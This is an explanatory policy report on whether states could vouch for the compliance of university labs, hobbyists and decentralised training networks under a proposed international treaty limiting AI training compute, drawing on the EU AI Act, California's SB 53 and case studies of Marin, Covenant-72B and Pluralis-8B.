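# Open-source and decentralised AI developers in international agreements: can any state promise their compliance?

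## What an AI agreement asks of a state and of developers

An international agreement on AI development would be a treaty, or a less formal pact between governments, that limits how people in the signatories' territory build AI. Most proposals focus on the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the few companies that train them. Those companies are large and well known, so governments can regulate them fairly easily. But university labs, non-profits, hobbyists and online projects also build and publish models, and no national regulator oversees them closely. An agreement would bind these independent developers only through the states where they live and work. Whether a state can credibly promise their compliance depends partly on law and partly on how people make AI models.

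### How developers make and publish a model

The models in question are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights (or parameters). To train a language model, a developer starts with random weights and feeds the network text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the network predicts the next token, the computer measures how far off the prediction was, and a standard procedure shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After billions or trillions of tokens, the weights hold whatever the model has learned.

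Running a finished model doesn't change its weights. Producing an answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can do it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. It takes more computation than producing an answer but far less than training a model from scratch. A hospital laboratory, for example, might fine-tune a general model on radiology reports. To do so on its own machines, it needs the weights, but it doesn't technically need the original developer's permission.

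AI developers differ in how much of a model they release. Many frontier companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the data and code are public. An open-source model comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its data for others to study and rebuild it. Journalists and companies often call both kinds "open source", but the difference matters to anyone drafting a treaty. Both give the recipient a working model, but an open-source release also shows much of how the model was made, which the recipient can use to make the next one.

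### Measuring training by its arithmetic

Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For an ordinary language model a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. For models that switch on only part of their network for each token, N includes only the active parameters.

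Suppose a university group trains a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. The compute is 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰), or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI data centres use, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision. One H100 working at half that speed would finish in a little under three days. With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, the compute rises a hundredfold, to 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and the same chip would need about nine months.

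A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The best-known proposal for a treaty based on such thresholds is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the compute in advance. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold lets through more capable models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that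 rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) today would need about a twenty-seventh of that in three years.

Drafters also need a unit for hardware, since chips vary in speed. An H100-equivalent is a quantity of AI chips with the computing speed of one H100. FLOP measure the work in a training run and H100-equivalents measure how fast hardware can do it, so limiting hardware also limits how much work anyone can finish in a reasonable time. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using faster 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

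### Rules an agreement might contain

The simplest rule is for states to ban any training run above a compute threshold, which MIRI's draft sets at 10²⁴ FLOP. Treaties have used numerical caps before. Scher and colleagues cite, among other precedents, the 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. A threshold can instead trigger supervision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that above a set amount of compute, developers should undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

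Other rules apply to chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that states can place checkable controls on chips more easily than on data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects. MIRI's draft would require each state to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and update the register at least every 90 days. The register would give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips and, where available, their serial numbers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests national rules that require reports on how data centres use their capacity. An international agency would harmonise and monitor these rules, and a separate pact would control the spread of advanced chips, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear weapons.

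Conditions on release apply after training. Belfield includes "release gates" among the next steps for national law. These would require a developer to satisfy some requirement before making a model available. Such a rule most burdens people whose purpose is to publish, because they can't undo a mistaken release once the weights are out, whereas a company that keeps its weights can switch the service off.

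Limits on research are the most contentious of the four. Scher and colleagues want states to restrict work on better training methods and work that would make the treaty harder to verify. They argue that AI capability depends on both compute and algorithms, so a treaty limiting only compute would still allow AI to advance through better algorithms. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but argue that it is necessary here.

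The choice among these rules determines how many people a state has to answer for. A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP affects only people who can assemble a lot of hardware. A chip register that starts at 16 H100-equivalents covers some university clusters. A rule about publishing weights or research findings may apply to a graduate student with a laptop, whose work leaves little trace until it appears online. A government could therefore be sure it was complying with one part of an agreement and have little idea whether it was complying with another.

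All of this is still only proposed, and as of early December 2026 no binding international limit on AI training is in force. In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling for first steps towards one. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that he urged member states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks within the next year. A day later he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July, was never meant to produce a treaty, GDN Online reported.

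States have been readier to discuss limits on AI than to accept them. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The same month, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Twenty-nine countries signed a treaty in July, but its purpose is to found an organisation for cooperation on AI, with headquarters in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*).

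Companies have also made their own promises. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, notes that the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House released with several leading AI companies, is voluntary. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported on 4 December that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the signatories of ten further principles. Such pledges cover only those who sign them, and a volunteer project with no legal existence has no one to sign on its behalf.

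### The state promises and other people build

A treaty puts the duty on the state. In the usual form, given in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement, each signatory agrees not to carry out training above the thresholds, "nor permit such training within its jurisdiction". A government can keep the first promise by giving orders to its own ministries, armed forces and laboratories. To keep the second, it needs a domestic law that binds everyone else, officials to enforce it, and a way to learn when someone breaks it.

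Governments have taken on duties of this kind before. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an act in 1998 to apply its rules to American companies and individuals, and it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents. A state that agrees to "not permit" an activity may be promising that no violation will occur or only that it will make specified efforts to prevent one.

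The other signatories then have to decide how far to rely on the promise. Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance. They compare its absence to the prisoner's dilemma, because two states that would both gain from a deal may refuse it if neither can tell whether the other is cheating. They call the state that tries to demonstrate compliance the Prover and the state that examines the evidence the Verifier. The Prover can open its own facilities to inspectors, but it must also vouch for independent developers it doesn't employ and in some cases has never heard of, so even an honest government might unknowingly give a false assurance.

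Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify such rules today, even for computations inside data centres, though they expect that five years of serious effort would make verification possible. They also assume, as a deliberately pessimistic premise, that developers will be able to train large models across several small sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, a government can't keep its promise by monitoring only the largest data centres.

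### Unregulated, unseen and unstoppable

People who doubt that a state could keep such a promise often describe independent developers as beyond its control. This can mean that no rule applies to the developers, that nobody knows what they are doing, or that nobody could stop them. Each of these can be true without the others, and each calls for a different response.

A developer is unregulated when no specific legal duty or supervising authority covers the work. A legislature can change that, but the treaty may be designed to leave the work unregulated. Under MIRI's draft, anyone may carry out a training run below 10²² FLOP without approval or monitoring, so the university group with its billion-parameter model would be unregulated and fully compliant. The group would probably also be easy to find, since academics publish their work under their own names.

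A developer is unseen when the authorities don't know that the activity is taking place. Larger operations are easier to detect. Scher and colleagues think that finding a data centre with 100,000 AI chips is easy and that finding one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that it may become quite difficult below 100. Their proposed register begins at 16 H100-equivalents, well below that level, and they admit that enforcing it is likely to be a challenge. Detection also depends on which government is looking. A home government can demand sales records and question the technicians who install the equipment, while a foreign one may have only satellite images and intelligence reports. A hidden developer is still subject to the law. Someone running a prohibited training job on 80 chips in a warehouse is in breach, and the police could switch the machines off once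 they learned the address.

An activity is unstoppable when nobody has the practical means to end it, even with clear laws and good information. The clearest example is the use of published weights. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and they accept that no treaty can feasibly prevent people from using models whose weights have been openly released. They think states could still prevent large modifications, so their draft sets a separate, lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models. Some writers make a similar claim about decentralised training, in which many owners contribute machines to one model, but it is less clear whether that is impossible to stop or only hard to stop. Whether a government can act also depends on timing. Before publication, one developer holds the weights, and a government can deal with that developer.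 Afterwards, copies sit on machines in many countries, and neither a new law nor a better inspectorate will recover them all.

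## Who the independent developers are and what ties them to a state

Before a developer publishes a model, a government can inspect or stop the work only if it has something to act on. That could be an organisation with a registered office, staff who can receive a court order, a donor who can withdraw money, chips in a building that inspectors can enter, or the website that stores the developer's files. Independent developers differ widely in how many of these they have, as the table shows.

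| | University or non-profit lab | Hobbyist | Network project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | The university or charity | None beyond the individual | Sometimes a company that writes the software, sometimes none |
| People | Staff and students, who usually sign their work | Often only a user name | Known programmers, possibly anonymous contributors |
| Money | Grants, donations, university budgets | The hobbyist's own | Investors, donations or cryptocurrency |
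| Chips | A campus cluster, a public supercomputer or donated cloud time | A home graphics card or rented cloud time | Contributors' machines |
| Host for files | Public sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub | The same sites | The same sites, sometimes with copies across the network |
| Location | A campus or office, and a data centre | A home that officials may have to trace | Many places, often in several countries |

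### Labs, hobbyists and networks

University and non-profit labs are the easiest to reach because they have addresses and payrolls. Some also depend on the state for their chips, which can tie them to it more closely than any regulator would. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how the EUROPA consortium prepared to train a very large open model on JUPITER, a publicly funded German supercomputer shared by hundreds of research projects. The consortium consists of Domyn, an AI company, and two institutes of the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It won its place through a European competition whose terms include strict compliance with the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. A government that owns the machine can write a treaty's limits into the conditions of use, possibly without a new statute, and cut off anyone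 who ignores them.

Hobbyists mostly fine-tune a model that somebody else trained, perhaps to write fiction or answer questions in a neglected language, and share the result online. They publish far more models than a regulator could review case by case. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, now hosts over three million public ones, according to the news digest AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. Some of these come from companies and universities, so the figure is only a loose upper bound on the number from hobbyists. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite a count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024, about twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

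To use the law against a hobbyist, officials first have to connect a user name with a person, who may live abroad. In practice the host is an easier target because Hugging Face is a company and can take a file down, though removal doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. Hobbyists also depend on other people's releases. Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text models on the site in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. A state that controls what its large developers publish therefore has some influence over what hobbyists will modify next year, even if it never identifies them.

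In network projects, such as those behind Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, a company or a core group of programmers may write the software, and a government can deal with them as it would with any small firm. The people who contribute the computers are harder to deal with. Each is within reach of at most one state, and the network may have no legal existence, which would leave a court with nobody to serve an order on. How much that matters depends on whether the project could continue without its founders.

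Companies that publish model weights, unlike independent developers, have clear ties to a state. Moonshot and Alibaba in China let anyone download some of their models, as do Mistral in France and IBM in the United States. Each has managers, offices and customers, and a home government that can order it to change course. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, as Özcan and colleagues note, though the rules deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. If China signed a treaty, it could tell Moonshot not to train or release a given model. But China could be confident of Moonshot's compliance and still know little about what its hobbyists were doing, so "open-source developers" is too broad a category for a treaty to use.

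### Marin, a large project that does its work in public

Marin is probably the best case for studying how much power a state has over an independent developer, because it is very large for its kind and publishes nearly everything it does. David Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford University in 2024, using 512 processor cores that Google provided through a scheme for researchers. Hall recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that their first model, with eight billion parameters, equalled or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests. A model with 32 billion parameters followed in the summer of 2025. On most days only one person kept its training run going, according to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

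Marin had by then reached the limit of what one employee and borrowed chips could do. Open Athena, a non-profit founded in 2024 to bring frontier AI to academia, took the project in and raised its full-time staff from one to ten. It now employs every engineer who works on Marin full time, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). That announcement, on 2 September 2026, also introduced Marin's biggest model so far. It has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for any one token, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens. The formula for training compute gives:

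C = 6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A single H100 working at half its peak speed would need about 160 years for this. Marin had 768 GB200s, a newer and faster Nvidia chip, and allowed about 80 days. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, accounts for the 18 trillion tokens. It ended on 5 November, nearly four weeks before the target of 1 December, according to Dial (2026), *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*.

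If the US government had wanted to intervene in the run, it could easily have identified the people and organisations involved. Open Athena is a registered non-profit with a chairman, a chief executive and an office in Boston. Hall thanks several of the engineers by name and says what each of them did. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the charity of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, donated the compute, and CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI hardware, supplied the chips. A judge could have addressed an order to any of them. Officials could also have followed the run on a public dashboard, and they would have had more than two months to decide whether to act.

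Some of these ties are weaker than they appear. Before this run, Marin had trained on Google's chips in Google's data centres. In the weeks before launch, the team moved its whole training system to Nvidia chips at CoreWeave. Hall also describes software that lets Marin schedule work on computers anywhere in the world. A project that can change supplier so quickly could, in principle, change country. This would be hard in practice, because few suppliers anywhere have 768 such chips to spare and a donor would have to agree to pay for them.

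Marin also chose to publish its dashboard and logs. A lab with the same budget could publish nothing, and outsiders would know far less. CoreWeave would still know that a customer had occupied hundreds of chips for months, and the lab's accountants would know who paid. For a run of this size, the supplier's records are therefore a better source than the developer's publications, because they exist whether or not the developer publishes anything.

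Staff numbers are a poor guide to how much a project can train. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) compares Marin's 32-billion-parameter model from 2025 with Snowball, a later Marin model that used a tenth of the compute. Dial puts Snowball at about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the 2025 run must have used roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴. A project with one full-time employee, using Google's hardware, had already passed the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training outright.

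### How much computing power universities and individuals have

Totals for the AI chips owned by universities and individuals are hard to find, and most available figures describe single machines. Stanford's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2* reports that researchers used 192 H100s on the university's Marlowe cluster to train a model called PSI-32B. At half of peak speed, 192 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in four months and match the Marin run's compute in ten, but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁵. These times assume that one project has sole use of the chips. Stanford allocates them in scheduled cycles, so a long run would need the university's repeated consent.

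The figures for JUPITER give a similar speed. Simpson reports about 1,300 tokens a second on each of 384 chips, for a test model with 32.8 billion active parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, that is close to 10¹⁷ operations a second. But the 384 chips hold only one copy of the model, and the consortium can train faster by running several copies in parallel if other projects leave enough of the machine free.

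Few academics have access to anything like this. Tim O'Donnell, a biologist who now works for Open Athena, told Bushwick (2026), in *Meet our team*, that he left academic research groups partly because the computing power he needed was out of reach for all but perhaps the largest labs. Open Athena says the same of most non-profits and even most commercial labs. Both have an interest in saying so, since Open Athena exists to fill that gap, but a simple calculation supports them. A hobbyist who rents one H100 for a week gets about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one eight-thousandth of the compute used in the Marin run.

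Few independent developers are therefore likely to train at 10²⁴ FLOP or above, and Marin did so only because first Google and then a foundation paid. This makes it somewhat easier for a government that has to vouch for such developers, because it can ask a handful of donors, cloud companies and supercomputing centres whom they are supplying. Those enquiries would not help it vouch for the much larger number of people who fine-tune models.

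### Developers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is an important test of how binding law treats independent developers, because it applies to people who give models away as well as those who sell them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. A "provider" can be a company, a public body or a private individual, in any country, who puts a model on the Union market under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". Another definition limits this to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads a model for fun may therefore fall outside the Act altogether, and a non-profit lab could try to argue that it does too.

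Developers covered by the Act have more obligations the more compute they use for training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a model will normally count as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning that its failures or misuse could do serious harm across the Union. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Marin's run used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 25 times the lower threshold and a quarter of the higher one. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if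 its abilities match those of the most advanced models, so a small developer can't be certain of avoiding the extra obligations.

Open-source providers have fewer duties in the lower tier. If the licence allows free use, modification and redistribution, and the weights and architecture are public, the provider needn't prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. A provider outside the Union also needn't appoint a representative inside it. The copyright policy and the data summary remain compulsory, and the exemptions no longer apply once a model is classed as a systemic risk. The documentation exemption makes sense for a project like Marin, which already publishes more than the documentation would contain. But the Act also waives the representative for the developers who are most likely to be hard to find, and a regulator needs such a contact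 when the developer is on another continent.

The Act excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A university can therefore train a model for months, and most of the Act's duties begin only when it releases the model to the public. The main exception is the duty to notify the Commission, which starts as soon as a provider knows that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold. A treaty that limits training would have to cover a stage of development that European law mostly does not regulate.

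People who modify models have even fewer obligations. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Marin's new model, that threshold would be about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, or more than fifty years on one H100 at half its peak speed. The smallest models that normally count as general-purpose take 10²³ FLOP to train, and a determined amateur with eight H100s could reach a third of that in about three months. Even above the threshold, the modifier has to document only the changes and the new data. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

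The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left this structure in place. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes, none of which changes the compute thresholds, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the duties for general-purpose models continue without a pause. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August.

Two of the changes do affect small developers. Since 2 December, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose and systems whose providers took no reasonable precautions against it. The Act exempts most open-source AI systems from its other rules, but this ban still applies to them. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) add only that the corrections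 expected of a provider when someone gets round the safeguards depend on how it released the system, and they give open-source release as an example. A person who republishes an image generator could come under the ban however little compute they used, if the release counts as a commercial activity.

The amended Act also gives the Commission's AI Office new powers to demand information, order remedies and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a provider's average daily turnover. Such penalties would hurt a company, but a volunteer project may well have no turnover. According to the same regulation, the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. If France or Germany promised in a treaty that its developers would comply, it would therefore be relying partly on Commission officials it doesn't direct.

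### California and the White House

American rules start at a much higher compute threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, forty times the compute of the Marin run. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Open Athena calls Marin's run the largest that anyone has conducted live and in the open, so SB 53 probably covers no independent developer who works in public.

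The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a safety accord at the White House: Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord is voluntary and commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

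No university, non-profit or network project is among the signatories. Open Magazine says the administration is considering giving the accord legal force, and if it did, the accord might still cover them. Open Athena has a chairman and could probably arrange an audit. A hobbyist has no board to provide oversight, so officials would have to decide whether to write a separate rule for hobbyists or leave them out.

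## Decentralised training and who can stop it

It is hardest for a state to promise the compliance of projects that train models over a decentralised network, and some of their founders say that nobody controls the network. To judge that claim, it helps to know how a network trains a model and which parts of the work still need a particular company or person.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community contributes the machines and no central entity coordinates them. Distributed training gives inspectors more sites to find, but an order to the organisation's managers would still stop the work at all of them.

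Decentralised training could leave a government with nobody to give orders to. However, Kryś and colleagues describe two ways a network can still be centralised. In algorithmic centralisation, the copies of the model synchronise through a single server, while in operational centralisation, an organisation assigns the work and monitors the machines. They found that no training protocol was fully decentralised by mid-2025, although some developers were aiming for this. Even INTELLECT-1, their example of decentralised training, admitted only approved participants.

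### Why training normally needs fast connections

Developers usually train large models on chips in one building because the chips have to exchange so much data. In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, every machine holds a full copy of the model. At each step, the machines take different batches of text, and each works out a correction for every weight. They then average their corrections and apply the result to every copy, which keeps the copies identical.

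The averaging takes up most of the bandwidth. A model with 8.6 billion weights needs 8.6 billion corrections, or about 17 gigabytes at two bytes each. The usual method sends roughly twice that much data over each machine's connection at every step, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. Servers in a data centre exchange tens of gigabytes a second, so each step's exchange takes about a second. Over a home connection of 200 megabits a second, it would take about 23 minutes. The Pluralis-8B run had 60,000 steps, so at that speed the exchanges alone would take more than two and a half years.

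Another arrangement is to split the model so that each machine holds only a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. This suits home graphics cards, which can't hold a whole large model, but the intermediate results are also bulky. In a model the size of Pluralis-8B, they come to 671 megabits for each passage of 4,096 tokens, which would take more than three seconds to send over the same home connection. Results have to be sent from one machine to the next six times for each passage, and the corrections then come back the other way.

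Ordinary training also stops when a single machine fails, because every machine must do its part before a step can finish. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. Meta owned the cluster and could restart from a saved copy each time. Volunteers may leave every few minutes, and a run that restarted after every departure would make little progress.

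### Training alone and synchronising rarely

The solution is to let each machine work alone for longer. In DiLoCo, a method Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The participants then combine the changes to their copies into a new shared model. Alexander Long's *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024) reports that such methods learn at a similar rate to standard ones with far less communication. Long has an interest in this conclusion because he founded Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B, but later runs have supported it.

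INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, used DiLoCo. Its machines worked alone for about 38 minutes and then spent about eight minutes synchronising, according to Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*. The Covenant run used a newer method, SparseLoCo, which also compresses what the machines send. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps and then made this calculation:

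change = shared weights − own weights after 30 steps

total = change + 0.95 × leftovers from the previous round

message = the largest values in the total, rounded

new leftovers = total − message

The participants averaged the messages, subtracted the average (only 65% of it late in the run) from the shared weights, and began the next round from the same point. They kept the changes they had not sent, so a small change left out of one round could build up and be sent in a later one.

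SparseLoCo cuts the amount of data that participants send by a factor of more than 4,000. It divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest values from each block. Each value takes two bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending the whole block at 32 bits a value would take 131,072 bits, which is 146 times as many. Participants also send messages only once every 30 steps, which cuts the total by a further factor of 30.

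### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI, the company that led the run, presented Covenant-72B in March 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters, and the participants trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about half the compute at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training, and about a fifth of the compute used in Marin's largest run. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds on the exchange, so their chips were busy roughly 94.5% of the time.

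The run was permissionless, meaning nobody had to approve participants in advance. At least 70 took part at some point, with an average of about 17 contributing to each round and a limit of 20 per round. Most were probably using servers in data centres, although BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes them as anonymous miners on home internet connections. The anonymity is plausible, but Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-centre chips that are each more than twice as fast as an H100. Their stated download limit of 500 megabits a second is hard to reconcile with their other figures. At the compression they describe, each message was about two gigabytes, so fetching 17 of them in 70 seconds would take nearly four gigabits a second.

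A state could therefore have found some of them through the companies that sold or rented out the hardware. Eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s, just above the threshold of 16 for MIRI's proposed chip register.

Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as many tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1% and Llama-2-70B 65.6%. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama-2-70B 84.3%. Earlier models trained over the internet did much worse on MMLU. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion parameters, scored 24.2%, about what guessing would achieve. Llama-2-70B trailed the best models of its day, such as GPT-4, so Covenant-72B was more than three years behind the frontier when it came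 out. Still, it removed most of the doubt about whether strangers could train a large model together.

### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis's attempt was harder in one respect because it used consumer graphics cards. Its system, Agora, divides a model into stages and gives each machine only one. Agora compresses the intermediate results a hundredfold before sending them over the internet. Machines that hold the same stage average 5% of their weights every 20 steps, in the background, so that none has to wait.

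Pluralis's training run lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. It trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens and used 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, about three times the threshold below which MIRI's draft requires no approval or monitoring. Outsiders contributed 330 machines, though Pluralis admitted only about 60 at a time. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster would have. The model learned almost as well as one that Pluralis trained on a dedicated cluster for comparison.

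Contributors came and went constantly, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. When a large group left at once around step 40,000, the model's prediction error rose briefly, then recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening. A government that ordered its own residents to disconnect might have had no more effect.

Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless but also state that it "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Both descriptions are fair, because anyone with a suitable machine could apply, while Pluralis ran the parts contributors couldn't do without.

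### What each run depended on

| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing contributors | A validator that scores each contribution | The Authorizer, a single service that Pluralis runs |
| Exchanging data | Cloudflare's commercial file storage | Direct links between machines, with saved copies in cloud storage |
| Coordination and payment | The Bittensor blockchain and its token | A directory spread across the machines, plus Pluralis's own monitoring |
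| Holding the model | Every participant had a full copy | Each contributor had one stage, while Pluralis had machines in all of them |
| Setting the training schedule | The Covenant team | Pluralis |

In the Covenant run, the validator decided whose work went into the model. It applied a participant's message to the model and measured whether the model's predictions improved on a small sample of text. It also compared the improvement on text the participant was supposed to have used with that on other text. If the message improved predictions more on the other text, the participant had probably copied someone else's work, and the validator gave them a negative score. The validator then picked the best contributors for the round and told everyone whose messages to download.

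Those messages went through Cloudflare, an American company. Each participant uploaded its message to its own Cloudflare storage space, and the others downloaded it from there. Participants did not have to connect to one another directly, but the whole exchange relied on one supplier. The Covenant team also steered the run while it was under way. It extended the schedule because fewer participants had turned up than expected, and it reduced the size of the shared updates when progress slowed late in training.

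The third thing the run relied on was Bittensor, a blockchain, or record kept jointly by many computers. Bittensor divides its work among "subnets", each with its own task, and rewards participants with tokens. Covenant-72B was trained on Subnet 3.

Pluralis had tighter control. The Authorizer checked that an applicant's machine was fast enough, that other machines could reach it and that it was running unmodified software, then issued a signed digital credential. Other machines could check this credential without contacting the Authorizer, so the run could have continued for a while if the Authorizer had gone offline. But the credentials soon expired, and Pluralis could expel anyone by declining to renew theirs. Over the run, 208 of 612 applicants got in.

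Pluralis's own machines mattered even more, because they did all the averaging and they alone held the first and last stages, without which the model could not take in text or produce a prediction error. Those two stages accounted for 30% of the network's computing power. If the company's 20 machines in the middle stages were of the same kind, Pluralis supplied more than half of the total. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the complete weights. This was true of the outside contributors, but Pluralis had machines in every stage and saved regular copies, so it could have assembled the whole model.

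### The quarrel over Bittensor

Within weeks of presenting its model, Covenant AI accused Bittensor of being centralised. Its founder, Sam Dare, announced on 9 April 2026 that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports his claim that Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, still controlled the network in practice. Three people jointly held the keys needed to approve upgrades, and Dare said that Steeves effectively controlled the group. He also accused Steeves of suspending the token payments to Covenant's subnets, which Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre, exits network as TAO falls 15%* describes as the team's income.

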